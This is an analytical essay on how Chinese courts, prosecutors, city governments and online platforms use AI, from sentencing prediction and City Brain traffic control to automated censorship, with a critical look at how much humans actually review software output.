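The system can now also advise prosecutors on whether to detain a suspect, and it can predict the likely sentence. It was trained on past verdicts and uses more than 50 variables, from the suspect's employment history to whether the victim has forgiven the offence. Wu and Lin (2026) studied the system in *When Algorithms Meet Justice*, using fieldwork and data from Shanghai's prosecution service. They found that prosecutors using it took 23% less time per case. Judges accepted 75.8% of the sentences that prosecutors recommended with its help, compared with 65.6% of those recommended without it.

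Judges turned down 242 of every 1,000 recommendations made with the system, and 344 of every 1,000 made without it. Prosecutors may have made better recommendations with the system. They may also have used it more in straightforward cases, where judges were likely to agree anyway. Judges have access to the same system, so some may have checked a recommendation against a prediction from the software that helped produce it. A higher acceptance rate would then mean that both offices had begun to rely on the same software, and the court would be a weaker check on the prosecutor.

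Wu and Lin's fieldwork points to some deference to the AI. Once a predicted sentence appeared on the screen, prosecutors found it very hard to depart from the prediction, even when the facts might have justified it. Psychologists call this anchoring. Wu and Lin suggest that judges should have to form an initial opinion before they consult the AI, which is roughly what Shenzhen requires before its system drafts a judgment.

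The predicted sentence can affect the outcome long before a judge sees the case. About 87% of Chinese criminal cases now go through a procedure in which suspects receive leniency for admitting guilt. Wu and Lin describe how a prosecutor might tell a suspect that the system predicts three to five years in prison, then offer to recommend the lower end in return for a guilty plea. Defence lawyers have no access to the system and often don't know that the prosecutor has used it. This makes the prediction hard for the suspect to challenge, and the suspect may assume it is neutral.

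Article 5 does not cover this bargaining, because the Supreme People's Court wrote it for courts, and prosecutors belong to a separate hierarchy. The judge keeps the formal authority to reject the sentence, but the bargaining that produced it centered on a software prediction. This use of AI probably gives software more influence over the length of prison terms than any other in the Chinese justice system.

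The University of Oxford survey describes similar tools for prosecutors in other provinces. In April 2025 Anhui, west of Shanghai, introduced a province-wide system that reviews files, drafts documents and looks for inconsistencies. Another program, Xiao Baogong, suggests punishments to both prosecutors and judges, who may ignore them.

### Agents in the courthouse

An AI agent may go on to the next step by itself, whereas drafting software only produces a document for someone to use. In 2026 the Shenzhen intermediate court, the Shenzhen Institute of Big Data and a centre at Tsinghua University published *Application Guidelines for "Agent Technology" in the Judicial Field*. According to the guidelines, the first danger is an improper transfer of core judicial powers. An agent might also misread an instruction, depart from legal procedure, or leak data.

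The guidelines prohibit courts from giving an AI agent the power to judge or approve, feeding it data that nobody has cleaned and reviewed, letting it use uncertified components, or switching off its safeguards, such as permission controls and audit logs.

These limits are clearer than article 5 about what a court must not hand over, but they don't specify which functions count as "core". Shenzhen already has agents that follow a case's progress, remind staff of the next step and, once a judge confirms, prepare procedural documents and archive the file. Archiving is not a judicial decision, but deciding whether a filing is complete or a defendant has received proper notice can determine whether someone gets a hearing. If a judge confirms such steps in batches, the agent has in effect taken them over. Other courts can use the guidelines as a reference but are not bound by them.

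### Personal liability and a pile of drafts

Sprick thinks that judges may find it comforting to let AI "share responsibility", especially in politically sensitive cases. Wu and Lin argue that when a sentence turns out to be wrong, the prosecutor, the judge and the developer can each blame the others or the algorithm. But Zhao Juhua, president of the Shenzhen intermediate court, told Xinhua that the judge makes the ruling and bears the responsibility, and that the system's records make every step traceable.

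The reply has some force, because a judge who must answer personally for a draft has a reason to read it, and a log showing that she approved it in 30 seconds could be used against her. Court presidents and division heads provide another check. They reviewed 14.2 million cases in 2025, according to Zhang's report, or roughly two for every five that Chinese courts closed.

Holding judges liable for mistakes works only if somebody finds the mistakes, and Shenzhen's judges have little time to check drafts. Spending an extra 30 minutes on each of 744 drafts would take 372 hours, nearly a fifth of a working year. A judge who does this will close fewer cases than her colleagues, which her superiors will notice at once, whereas she may never face a complaint if she skips the checks, particularly as appeals are becoming rarer. Liability can even encourage judges to defer to the software, because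 a judge who followed it can defend a wrong judgment by saying that the court's own system supported it, while one who departed from it must defend the decision as her own.

So it matters how often judges reject what the software produces, but there is very little direct evidence. The white paper reports how much the system is used. By the end of August 2026, the system had helped to read 609,000 case files, assisted in 269,000 hearings and drafted 678,000 documents. Judges seem to use it much less in hearings than for paperwork, which may mean they are selective, although some cases need no hearing and others need several documents. Newsgd reported that it was used in 95% of the city's civil, commercial and administrative cases, so few judges can be exercising their right to avoid it altogether.

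Wu and Lin's 24% measures how often judges disagreed with prosecutors who had used AI. It is the closest figure to a rejection rate, but it doesn't measure how often anyone disagreed with the AI itself. Liu and Li's experiment tested whether drafting reinforces a judge's first opinion, not whether judges correct bad drafts.

Shenzhen's court could produce better evidence from records it already keeps. Its logs cover both the system's analysis and the judge's decisions, so in principle the court could measure how much of each draft remains in the signed judgment and whether judges change drafts more in cases that an appeal court later overturns.

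## City brains and language models in government offices

Software now makes some small decisions outright in Chinese city governments and prepares many larger ones. It can change a traffic light without anyone's approval, whereas a court's judgment has no effect until a judge signs it. In Hangzhou, a platform called City Brain has set the timing of some traffic lights since 2016. Other cities have since built their own city brains, which pool data from cameras, sensors and agencies to direct traffic and other services. In early 2025, city governments also began giving large language models to their office staff.

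### How City Brain changes a traffic light

Caprotti and Liu (2020), in *Platform urbanism and the Chinese smart city*, date the project to April 2016, when Hangzhou's government asked the technology company Alibaba for help with traffic. The trial began that October. The system works roughly as follows:

1. Cameras and sensors at junctions record passing vehicles.
2. Software combines these records with other data, such as drivers' positions from the map apps on their phones.
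3. It estimates how fast traffic is moving on each road and how long drivers are waiting.
4. It calculates new signal timings and sends them to the lights.

If 40 cars are queuing on one road and five on the cross street, the software can give the busier road a longer green light without an official approving the change. It can also turn a series of lights green for an ambulance.

Alibaba's software assigns police officers to accidents and other incidents, but the officers decide what to do when they arrive. The company trained it to recognise 12 kinds of incident, including jaywalking and hit-and-runs. Since the 2018 version, it has sent alerts straight to the phones of a force of 200 traffic officers, without a dispatcher.

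Caprotti and Liu cite figures of more than 2,500 incidents a day and 95% accuracy. If that means 95% of the reports are correct, about 125 a day are wrong. Some of these errors only waste an officer's time, but others may lead to penalties. A taxi driver told them that if a camera caught someone walking around the car at the wrong moment, the system would record the driver as "rude" to a passenger. The penalty was three licence points and 100 yuan (about $14). This is one driver's account, but if nobody checks the footage first, the driver has to get a mistaken penalty cancelled.

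City Brain leaves many other decisions to people. *Urban management in authoritarian China*, a chapter by Lin, Wang and Tsai in *Reshaping the State*, describes a service for more than 350 elderly people who live alone. If someone's electricity use drops sharply, the platform sends a social worker a request to visit. The platform also tracks companies' electricity use, and officials used this data to see which companies had resumed production after the pandemic.

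| What the software does | Examples | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Acts by itself | Retimes signals, clears a route for an ambulance, sends an officer to an accident | Set the rules in advance and deal with mistakes afterwards |
| Alerts someone | Reports a sharp drop in an elderly person's electricity use | Decide whether to visit |
| Displays information | Shows how many cars are on the road or which companies are using power | Decide whether to do anything |

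In practice, staff may have to treat an alert as an order. If social workers must answer every alert and their managers count the ones they miss, the software in effect determines whom they visit that day.

### How much traffic improved

Most of the published results come from Alibaba, which sells the platform, or from officials who use it. Alibaba reported that average speeds rose by 15.3% and peak-hour congestion fell by 9.2%. Kazinform's *AI-driven technology reshaping city traffic in China* reports that the speed increase applied to roads with 128 controlled junctions, not the whole city. Alibaba Cloud's *City Brain* reports that in Xiaoshan, the district where the trial began, trips were three minutes shorter on average and emergency vehicles arrived seven minutes sooner, halving their response time.

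These figures appear to compare the same roads before and after the software was installed, so they would also include the effect of anything else that changed at the time, such as drivers choosing other routes. A fairer test would compare these roads with similar ones where the signals did not change.

Another popular figure is Hangzhou's fall from fifth place among China's most congested cities in 2016 to 57th in 2018. *Urban AI in China* (Marvin, While and colleagues, 2022) traces it to AutoNavi, a map company that Alibaba owns. A ranking also depends on other cities, so Hangzhou could have dropped several places without its own traffic moving any faster.

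*Future Cities Advisory Outlook 2025* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2025), written for the United Nations agency UN-Habitat, reports that the number of cars registered in Hangzhou rose by 65% in nearly a decade while the city's congestion index hardly changed. The principal author, Wang Jian, founded Alibaba's cloud business and helped launch City Brain, so this isn't an independent assessment either.

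The report also contains a reason to doubt that comparison. An early finding from City Brain was that only about 300,000 of Hangzhou's roughly 3 million registered cars were on the road at peak times. Wang and colleagues conclude that registrations are a poor guide to traffic. If so, a 65% rise in registrations need not have put 65% more cars on the road, and keeping the index steady may have been easier than it sounds.

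Two results from elsewhere offer some support. The Shanghai police say that an AI model at 360 junctions raised average speeds by 12.9%, according to Shanghai Municipal Government's *AI takes the wheel in Shanghai's traffic battle* (2026). Wang and colleagues cite a study in *Nature Communications* which found that data-driven signals cut peak-hour travel times by 11% in China's 100 most congested cities. A 15.3% increase in speed shortens a journey by about 13%, so the three results are close. City Brain probably sped up traffic on the roads it controlled, but its effect on the whole city is much less certain.

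### From traffic lights to virtual assistants

In 2018, City Brain 2.0 extended the system to 420 square kilometres in three districts. It controlled 1,300 traffic lights, at about a quarter of the crossroads there, and drew on 3,500 cameras. The city also began using the platform for firefighting, health care and tourism. By the end of that year, 15 other Chinese cities and Kuala Lumpur had adopted it. A June 2020 upgrade added modelling of emergencies such as typhoons. Some sources called it version 3.0, but the city used the same number again five years later.

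Hangzhou launched City Brain 3.0, the current version, on 31 March 2025, according to China Daily's *Hangzhou launches City Brain 3.0, advancing smart governance* (2025). This version added DeepSeek-R1, a language model from a Hangzhou start-up that had attracted worldwide attention two months earlier. Residents can ask a virtual police officer how to register their household, or another assistant about medical insurance. A mental health assistant that offers advice on sleep disorders had already served 1.8 million users.

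The new version also monitors geological surveys for construction risks. It had covered 1,743 projects and issued 2,434 alerts, or about 1.4 per project. The figures don't show whether the dangers were real or whether anyone stopped work because of the alerts. Going by China Daily's account, version 3.0 mainly expanded the information the platform can give people. The clearest case of software acting alone is still the traffic signal, which dates from the first version.

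Cugurullo (2021) argues in *One AI to rule them all* that city brains concentrate the government of a city in a single AI. Engineers can keep adding functions to a digital platform, so a system built for traffic can take on waste, energy, health care and finance. Data that an agency collected for one purpose becomes available for others. Cugurullo expects officials to take part in fewer and fewer decisions, until power over many cities lies with one system that most residents can't understand.

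The platform has certainly spread in the way Cugurullo describes, but its spread doesn't show who controls each added function. An official in Hangzhou's transport department told Caprotti and Liu that seven of its employees worked on City Brain's design. Their leader had told them that the software should meet the department's demands, not determine them. Lin and Wang found that programmers couldn't write useful software until a department had decided which problem to solve. Programmers had trouble with social credit, for instance, because officials hadn't decided on the scores or the punishments.

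City brains also haven't connected the bureaucracy as fully as Cugurullo's argument requires. Zhengzhou, a city in central China, had used smart city technology for years when torrential rain struck in July 2021. Its monitoring and flood control systems performed poorly, and many people died or were injured. Lin and Wang partly blame the city's divided bureaucracy, which kept information from moving between departments. This looks more like many departments sharing a platform, sometimes unsuccessfully, than one AI running a city.

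### Better information, same promotions

Lin and Wang doubt that city brains change officials' goals. City Brain gives cadres more information, but their performance reviews still reward stability above most other goals, so they use the information to pursue the same ones as before.

Suppose City Brain alerts a district official to a broken lift in a block of flats and a crowd gathering outside a bank. If a protest could ruin her appraisal and a broken lift would barely affect it, she will deal with the crowd first. Before City Brain, she would have dealt with them in the same order but acted later.

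Lin and Wang support the argument with interviews of ten grassroots cadres and three scholars at official institutions, conducted between June 2020 and May 2022. They also point to Hangzhou's "special teams", which coordinate several departments. Disease control and traffic policing had their own teams, while a single general team handled schools, jobs, utilities and welfare.

The argument is persuasive about officials' priorities, but some of the evidence is weaker. Lin and Wang also list special teams for tourism and environmental protection, which are not obviously matters of public order. The interviews took place during the pandemic, when almost any government would have put disease control first. Lin and Wang suggest that officials may provide the service for elderly people mainly because they fear protests if someone dies of neglect. That may be true, but if a welfare check counts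 as keeping order, it is hard to think of a service that would count against the theory. They don't claim that their conclusions hold outside Hangzhou, a relatively rich city.

Li, Fan and Nie (2023), in *Making governance agile*, found larger changes in Pingshan, a district of Shenzhen. In 2019 its government combined its hotlines and other complaint channels into one platform. Suppose a resident reports overflowing rubbish:

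1. The software analyses the report and assigns it to an agency and a frontline worker.
2. The worker has to deal with the problem by a deadline, and the platform issues a warning if the deadline passes.
3. The platform records each step, and both the resident and officials can follow its progress.
4. If several residents keep reporting the same problem, the platform alerts more senior officials.

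Some cases start without a complaint. By 2022 the district was using 20 algorithms to search video footage for problems such as rubbish and illegal street selling, and the platform passed what they found to the relevant department.

The district says its average time to process a request fell to a sixtieth of the earlier figure, so a request that once took five days would now take two hours. Li and colleagues call the arrangement an "AI cage" because it regulates and monitors frontline workers. The agency that first receives a task remains responsible until it finds a solution, which makes it harder for departments to pass a complaint back and forth.

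AI may not be the only reason complaints were handled faster. Residents with a noise complaint used to be sent between the environmental bureau and the housing authority. To stop this, Pingshan published a handbook listing which agency was responsible for what. The handbook, a deadline and a rule against passing cases on could have helped even if clerks had sorted every complaint by hand. The speed figure comes from the government and doesn't show whether residents were happy with the answers.

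Pingshan first required workers to respond within one working day. This proved too short for complicated problems, so the government then set different deadlines according to urgency.

Both accounts could be right, because Lin and Wang explain which problems officials choose to work on, while Li and colleagues explain how the work changes once a platform manages it. Pingshan's platform may also change officials' incentives slightly. District leaders used to be unlikely to see an ignored complaint about rubbish, but now it can appear in a morning briefing. Whether that affects anyone's promotion depends on the appraisal system, as Lin and Wang would expect.

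### DeepSeek in the office

Older city brain software mostly handled video, locations and structured records. Language models can also read a complaint in ordinary language, draft a notice or compare an application with the rules. Local governments adopted DeepSeek's R1 within weeks of its release in January 2025. Shenzhen made it available to all city agencies on 16 February, according to EyeShenzhen's *DeepSeek-R1 powers SZ's government services* (2025). Nearby Zhuhai installed it for government work and the city's public hotline, according to SMM's *Zhuhai Launches DeepSeek Large Model for Government Affairs and Hotline Services* (2025).

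The best-known example is Futian, another district of Shenzhen, which introduced 70 AI "employees" that month. These are programs, not robots or legal members of staff. *AI 'employees' help streamline city services* (Wang, 2025), a China Daily report by a different Wang from City Brain's founder, gives the district's figures. The programs handle 11 kinds of service, including processing documents, reviewing investment projects and assigning tasks. According to the district, producing a government circular now takes a few minutes instead of five days, checking takes 90% less time, more than 95% of documents are formatted correctly, and error rates are below 5%.

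How serious an error rate just under 5% is depends on the errors. For the licensing official with 200 files to clear by evening, it would mean nearly ten mistakes a day. A misplaced heading does little harm, but a wrongly rejected application could make someone lose their business. The district's figures don't separate minor errors from serious ones, or show whether the errors were counted before or after a person had checked the work.

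Gao Zeng, deputy head of the district's digital services bureau, said that the programs only assist civil servants. Each program has a human supervisor who is accountable for everything it does, which makes it clearer who takes the blame than in many offices. But a supervisor needs time to find mistakes, and the district presents the time saved on checking as one of the main benefits.

Futian had automated some office work before DeepSeek. Li and colleagues describe a software robot that processed drainage permit applications by imitating a person using a mouse and keyboard. Staff once spent nearly ten minutes on each application, finding documents and copying information. With the robot, they entered the applicant's company code and the process took one or two minutes. The robot followed fixed rules, so it mostly saved typing. By contrast, a language model's review of an investment project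 may affect whether the project goes ahead.

Shenzhen's planners also use AI to help decide where the city needs schools. Wang and colleagues report that the system has helped review more than 500 projects and that approval times have fallen from several days to a few hours. They also report an efficiency gain of about 50%, which seems inconsistent with such a large drop unless most of the work happens outside the approval stage. Neither figure measures how often planners rejected the system's advice.

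### The October 2025 guidelines

On 10 October 2025, eight months after the rush to adopt DeepSeek, the central government published guidance on language models and similar large AI models in government. The Cyberspace Administration wrote it with the National Development and Reform Commission, China's main economic planning agency. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *Guidelines for the Deployment and Application of Artificial Intelligence Large Models* (2025) serve as a "basic reference" for departments at every level. They suggest 13 uses in four groups:

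- **Public services:** answering questions, helping with applications, and matching people and companies to policies that could benefit them.
- **Social governance:** inspecting infrastructure, assisting law enforcement, and predicting market risks.
- **Office work:** drafting documents, finding information, and assigning tasks.
- **Decision support:** warning of disasters, advising on emergencies, assessing policies, and reviewing projects.

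In most of these uses, the model gives a person advice, a draft or a warning. Assigning tasks is closer to making a decision. The guidelines describe software that sorts incoming documents, calls and work orders, ranks them by priority and helps distribute them. A hotline operator may be able to correct the result, but if she doesn't, the software determines which department receives a complaint and how soon.

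The two agencies tell departments to define the boundaries of each use and keep AI in a "supportive" role. The rule doesn't list decisions that software must not make, set a minimum time for reviews or require departments to record how often staff reject a model's advice. A department could comply by giving every program a supervisor, as Futian did, even if the supervisors had no time to check anything.

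The guidelines are more detailed about services for the public, such as chatbots and help with applications. Departments must strictly enforce procedures for reviewing content, warn users about the model's limitations and label what it produces. To prevent "hallucinations", meaning false statements that a model presents as fact, they should adopt reasonable measures, including:

- manual review;
- automatic monitoring of content as the model generates it;
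- checking one model's answers against those of others.

Human review is therefore one of three possible safeguards, and the other two are automated. The guidelines let departments consider the type of service and what is technically possible, so a department could reasonably rely on software to check a chatbot. This makes sense for a service that answers thousands of people at midnight, but it also means that "supportive" AI may give a resident government advice that no official has read.

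Checking one model against another works best when they make different mistakes. If two models each get one answer in 20 wrong, and their mistakes are unrelated, both will be wrong on only about one question in 400. But if both were trained on the same outdated regulation, they may both repeat it, and in the worst case the second model would catch none of the first one's mistakes. A person who knows that the regulation has changed would notice the error.

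To prevent leaks, the agencies also forbid staff to enter state secrets, internal work secrets or sensitive information into models that aren't cleared for them. They warn that harmless pieces of data may reveal something sensitive when a model combines them. They also tell departments to keep logs and audit them regularly. These logs could show whether officials ever correct a model, although they appear in the guidelines under security.

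In principle, governments at county level and below should use the models and computing power of the government above them instead of building their own. Cities must follow their province's requirements. Sharing avoids paying for hundreds of similar systems, and many counties would struggle to test a model properly. But a province's decisions or mistakes about a model or its safeguards can then affect every county office. Counties can still launch their own applications on the shared system.

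The agencies also warn against "digital formalism", including needless construction, repeated requests for data, and forced or ineffective use of AI. They probably included this warning because some local governments had bought software that their staff did not find useful. This fits Lin and Wang's view that cadres may gain more from being seen to adopt AI than from using it well.

### Who gained and lost discretion

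Officials have clearly handed some quick, repetitive decisions to software: how long a traffic light stays green, which officer goes to an accident and, in Pingshan, which agency receives a complaint. Each decision is minor, but together they determine how long people wait and whose problems get attention first. There is much less evidence that software decides permits, school places or investment projects. It prepares those decisions, and officials keep the formal authority to make them. How much control officials have in practice depends on how often they change the software's output, and neither Hangzhou nor Futian has published that figure.

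Dispatchers and frontline workers have lost the most discretion. A Pingshan worker can no longer quietly put off a difficult complaint, because the platform sets a deadline and records the delay. County governments have lost some of their freedom to choose technology. District leaders have gained power because they can see work that their subordinates could once hide. Provincial offices have also gained power because they choose models for everyone below them. The transport officials who specified City Brain's design gave up control of individual traffic lights but gained influence over all of them at once. Residents may have gained a little influence too, because repeated complaints can now reach senior officials automatically.

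Retiming a traffic light and sending a rubbish complaint to the right office are neither surveillance nor enforcement, so they are evidence against the view that China delegates decisions to AI only in those areas. But such services are hard to separate from surveillance and enforcement in practice. The police lead Hangzhou's traffic team, and City Brain can use the city's cameras to follow a suspect's car as well as to count the vehicles waiting at a junction.

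## Automated censorship

When someone in China posts online, software examines the post before any person does, and it often removes posts it flags without human review. Private companies do most of this censorship on their own websites and apps. The authorities tell them what content must not appear and hold them liable for any that does.

### From directive to filter

In *Service-Level Censorship*, Batke and Edelson distinguish censorship by online services from the "Great Firewall", which separates the Chinese internet from the foreign one. A group chat between WeChat users in China never reaches the firewall, so WeChat's owner, Tencent, has to censor it. Batke and Edelson count a removal as censorship only if the government asks for it and a company that refuses faces real consequences. Deleting advertisements for a rival platform is ordinary content moderation, though the same reviewers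 may also do the censoring.

The authorities sometimes tell platforms exactly what to remove. In August 2023 they ordered platforms to remove everything about a band called Slap, including its videos, lyrics, hashtags and merchandise, but let them keep posts criticising it. In most cases, though, companies have to work out for themselves what to ban. Researchers have repeatedly found that blocklists differ between companies and change over time, which suggests that no master list exists. Batke and Edelson point out that an official list would give platforms an excuse for publishing anything missing from it. Without one, a company that is unsure what is allowed has a reason to censor more than it may need to.

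The authorities also check on the companies. In 2020 the Cyberspace Administration hired an institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences to develop a system that would post illegal material on commercial platforms and test their responses in real time.

In January 2019 an industry association under the national broadcasting regulator told short-video apps to vet every video before publication and to set up review teams with a "strong political sense", according to TechNode (2019). Wu Danjun, a Shanghai lawyer who analysed the rules, notes that a platform needs at least one reviewer for every 1,000 new videos a day. A platform with 10 million new videos a day would need at least 10,000 reviewers. If that minimum number of reviewers watched every video in full, each would have about 29 seconds per video in an eight-hour day.

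Few Chinese rules on automated systems specify how many human staff a company needs. The association's rule does, and although it is not law, the association can publicly criticise or expel a member that breaks it. The rule sets how many reviewers a company must employ, but not how much they must review. Wu reads it as allowing software to publish any video it classifies as harmless, so that only suspicious videos need to go to a person.

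When Beijing's broadcasting regulator inspects online video companies, its checklist calls for a written procedure for reviewing programmes before broadcast and records showing that staff follow it. The model procedure has three rounds of review and makes an identifiable person responsible for any problem. A company could pass with complete records even if its reviewers barely looked at the videos.

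### One post about a flood

Suppose a resident of Zhengzhou posts a photograph of a flooded underpass and writes that officials are hiding the number of deaths. The platform's software first checks the words against a blocklist. Some terms are banned on their own, and others only in combination. A reviewer at one large company said that "concentration camp" was acceptable alone but not alongside "Xinjiang". If "Zhengzhou", "flood" and "deaths" are already a banned combination, the software removes the post without a reviewer seeing it.

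If not, a classifier, a program trained on earlier examples, estimates how likely the post is to break the rules. The platform might publish anything that scores below 0.3, block anything above 0.9 and send the rest to a human reviewer. The flood post, with a score of 0.6, would go to a reviewer.

Alibaba Cloud's *Human review*, the manual for a moderation service it sells, shows how such a queue can work. The software labels each item "pass", "review" or "block". By default, staff see only the last two groups, so nobody checks what the software has passed. A reviewer can reverse a label, and the service then applies that decision to all identical content. The service keeps results for at most seven days, and if nobody looks at a blocked item in that time, the software's decision stands. The manual's examples include pornography and terrorism, not political criticism, but the sequence matches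 what Batke and Edelson report about political filters.

A front-line reviewer then deletes the flood post or lets it through, and a second reviewer checks the result. If the post starts to spread, it may face further checks. Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, says it reviews content more often and more strictly as traffic grows, according to a news report carried by Ganhuoku (2025). Regulators have also asked for more human attention to items that reach many people at once. The state-run news site Huanqiu reported that in March 2022 the Cyberspace Administration proposed requiring a person to review every pop-up news alert.

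People whose posts are censored may never find out. By 2012 the microblogging platform Weibo had begun hiding some posts from everyone except their authors. Other platforms push a post so far down the search results that hardly anyone finds it. Authors who think others can see their posts have no reason to complain, and users have no formal way to appeal.

The platform normally publishes posts before reviewers check them. Around sensitive dates, it reviews them first, according to ChinaFile. The most important date is 4 June, the anniversary of the 1989 crackdown on protesters in Beijing. If the flood post were submitted that week, it would stay offline until someone approved it.

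### Three seconds per item

The reviewer who explained the rule about "concentration camp" uses the name Chen Lijia. He has worked since 2020 for the company that runs China's largest search engine, and he described his job to the diaspora magazine Mang Mang in 2024. ChinaFile and Table.Media's *Online control* (2025) both published translations. He said that AI does the first round of review. Front-line reviewers then inspect more than 10,000 items a day, and second-line reviewers like him inspect 40,000 to 50,000 a day that a colleague has already seen.

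An eight-hour day has 28,800 seconds. Some moderators work longer, and former employees of big internet companies described shifts of 14 or 15 hours to Sixth Tone, so the table also includes a twelve-hour day.

| Reviewer | Items a day | Seconds per item, eight hours | Seconds per item, twelve hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front-line | 10,000 | 2.9 | 4.3 |
| Second-line | 50,000 | 0.6 | 0.9 |

These figures allow nothing for breaks. Managers first asked Chen Lijia to check 60,000 to 70,000 items a day, which he couldn't do.

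In three seconds, a reviewer can recognise a famous photograph or read a short comment, but can't follow an argument or look anything up. At 0.6 seconds per item, a reviewer can't be considering each one separately. Alibaba Cloud's service has buttons that pass or block many items at once, and a reviewer who spent half a minute on a screen of 50 pictures would work at about this speed. That may be a sensible way to find the one picture that doesn't belong, but it doesn't provide a second opinion on the other 49. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the second reviewer rarely becomes informed, so the earlier decision nearly always stands.

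Reviewers also know little about the rules they apply. Chen Lijia said the company had never let him see its moderation policies. His training on posts about the camps in Xinjiang consisted of watching a documentary, with no discussion afterwards. He once argued with his bosses over a post asking why Chiang Kai-shek, the Nationalist leader, hadn't had Mao Zedong assassinated in Chongqing. Chen Lijia thought the question was harmless but deleted it as ordered. He realised only later that the post was a problem because it suggested anyone might have killed Mao.

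Human reviewers exercise only a narrow kind of judgement. They recognise material that the software misses, but seldom decide whether the public should see it. A Shenzhen judge, even with less than three hours per case, has far more freedom to reject the software's output.

The workload figures come from one anonymous employee of one company. In Global Voices' *Confessions from a Chinese censorship worker* (2023), a reviewer at another major platform also described assembly-line checking of huge quantities of text, pictures and audio. This makes the first employee's account more believable but doesn't confirm the figures.

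### What people still do

Ryan, Allen and colleagues (2025) conclude in *The party's AI* that AI now does much of the work of online censorship, including scanning posts, flagging likely violations and deleting banned material within seconds. They wrote the study for the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think tank that advises Australia's government. The Human Rights Foundation, an advocacy group, funded it.

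Their evidence on automation comes largely from companies' descriptions of their own products, which are partly advertising, and doesn't show what share of removals happens without human involvement. They have more direct evidence on human reviewers, from more than 100 job advertisements posted in 2025. Employers asked for "political acumen", a sense for news and an eye for emerging online trends. Some wanted people who could read Uyghur or Tibetan, languages that Chinese models handle poorly.

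The advertisements also asked reviewers to improve the software by reporting what it had wrongly blocked or passed. Similarly, when Chen Lijia notices a new coded phrase, he reports it to his superiors, who add it to the filter, so reviewers are less likely to have to catch it again. One such phrase was "egg hole", from a family of jokes about the death of Mao's son in the Korean War.

Most of these jobs paid 3,000 to 6,000 yuan a month (about $420 to $840). A reviewer who inspects 10,000 items a day, 22 days a month, inspects 220,000 items, so each inspection costs 0.2 to 0.4 US cents in wages. At that price, a company can afford to have people review doubtful cases even when its software is fairly good.

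ChinaFile reports that over 20% of the more than 100,000 employees at ByteDance, which owns Douyin, are content moderators. Batke and Edelson cite an Open Technology Fund study that counted over 1.7 million censorship-related job advertisements between 2015 and 2022. The study found no evidence that advances in text or image analysis had significantly affected hiring. But it ended just as large language models, which handle context much better than the filters of that period, were becoming widely available.

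Ryan and colleagues expect better AI to reduce the remaining need for human censors. Chen Lijia thinks companies will always need them, because machines catch only what is obvious. He gave the example of two words that are harmless apart but forbidden together, which software can now detect without much difficulty. It is harder for software to know what the authorities decided that morning, and improving its language skills doesn't solve that problem.

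### Censorship as a product

The law requires every company that lets users post to censor what they post, including small companies that can't afford thousands of reviewers. Ryan and colleagues argue that this duty has created a market for censorship tools. Tencent sells smaller firms a version of the moderation tools it uses on its own apps. Baidu, the search company, sells one product that screens text, images, audio, video and live streams, and another that organises human reviewers and records each decision. Clients can run Baidu's screening software on their own servers, which suits state bodies that have to keep data in China.

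A small forum that buys an automated censorship service probably adopts many of the supplier's choices about what counts as risky. The forum remains liable for what it publishes, but its staff may not know why the software blocked something. A supplier's mistake can also affect all its customers at once.

A related industry sells clients reports on what people are saying online. It grew out of a scandal in June 2007, when parents searching for missing children helped expose brick kilns in Shanxi province that held more than 400 workers, some of them children, in slave-like conditions. Public anger spread online faster than officials could contain it. State media, universities and private firms then began selling "public opinion monitoring", and by 2013 local governments made up 57% of the clients. Eefung, a company in Changsha, says its software lets analysts produce these reports more than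 ten times as efficiently. In 2026 the German Marshall Fund's *Outsourcing Influence* described the business as a large for-profit market with close ties to the Party-state.

An official who learns of an angry discussion through monitoring may have it deleted, answer it or deal with the complaint. Platforms separately report influential users to the authorities, and people can go to prison for what they post.

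### The leaked dataset

In March 2025 researchers described files that seemed to show a language model doing this sort of monitoring. Marc Hofer, who writes the newsletter NetAskari, had found the files on an unsecured server linked to Baidu. Global Voices reports that they total 300 gigabytes and include 133,000 pieces of content. A news article of 2,000 Chinese characters takes about 6 kilobytes, so the articles' text can account for only a tiny part of the total.

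China Media Project's *China's AI Content Dragnet* (2025) analysed a small portion of a larger set of articles. Each article came with the same instruction for an AI model to act as a "meticulous and serious data annotator for public sentiment management". The model had to assign the article to one of 38 categories and return the answer in a format that other software could read. The instruction marked military matters, social developments and current affairs as the most important categories. "Social developments" covered social problems, hardship and emergencies. Taiwan's politics was the only specific example given in any category.

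Most of the articles dated from February to December 2024. Some were sensitive, such as advice for the families of people Shanghai police had detained without charge. Others repeated the official line, including a bulletin about goodwill between Chinese and Indian soldiers on their border. The model had to identify each article's subject, not judge whether the article was true or disloyal.

The files are good evidence that somebody prepared a language model to sort articles for public opinion monitoring, and that politics and unrest were the priorities. Such a model can catch articles that a blocklist would miss, because it can recognise a story about a local protest even if the story contains no banned word. Xiao Qiang, a censorship researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, said such a model would make information control more efficient and fine-grained.

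The files don't show that the model deleted anything, since sorting an article is a different step from removing it. They also don't show who owned the data or whether the sorting ever went into regular use. China Media Project writes in one place that the files strongly suggest Baidu was automating its reviewers' work, and in another that it couldn't confirm Baidu as the source. The second statement is safer because Baidu rents out computing power, so the files may have belonged to a customer. It's also unclear whether a regulator required the 38 categories or a company invented them.

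### Why harmless posts disappear

A platform that can't be sure about a post has to choose between two possible mistakes. Let *p* be the chance that the post breaks the rules, *L* the platform's loss if it publishes a forbidden post, and *c* its loss if it blocks a harmless one. On average, blocking is cheaper when *pL* is greater than (1 − *p*)*c*, which is the same as

*p* > *c* / (*c* + *L*).

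If allowing a forbidden post would harm a platform 99 times as much as blocking a harmless one, the platform should block any post with more than a 1% chance of breaking the rules. Most of the posts it blocks near that threshold will be harmless. If the penalty rises tenfold in the week of 4 June, the threshold falls to about 0.1%. Vague rules lead to more harmless posts being blocked, because a platform can rarely be certain that a post about a sensitive subject is safe.

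Even an accurate filter will flag many harmless posts if forbidden ones are rare. Suppose a platform receives 10 million posts a day, of which 10,000 break the rules. A filter that catches 95% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest would flag 9,500 forbidden posts and 99,900 harmless ones. Checking all of them would take only eleven reviewers working at Chen Lijia's speeds.

But human reviewers, like the filter, may err toward deletion. Chen Lijia said the only pressure he felt came from fear of making mistakes, and the mistake that terrified him was missing something he should have censored. If nobody punishes reviewers for deleting too much, human review won't save many harmless posts.

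Platforms that block too much risk losing users, who come for lively discussion. Blake Miller, a social scientist who studied censored posts and internal chat logs from Weibo, found that platforms sometimes disobeyed directives because they wanted to keep users engaged. This incentive limits over-blocking somewhat, though probably less around politically sensitive dates and subjects.

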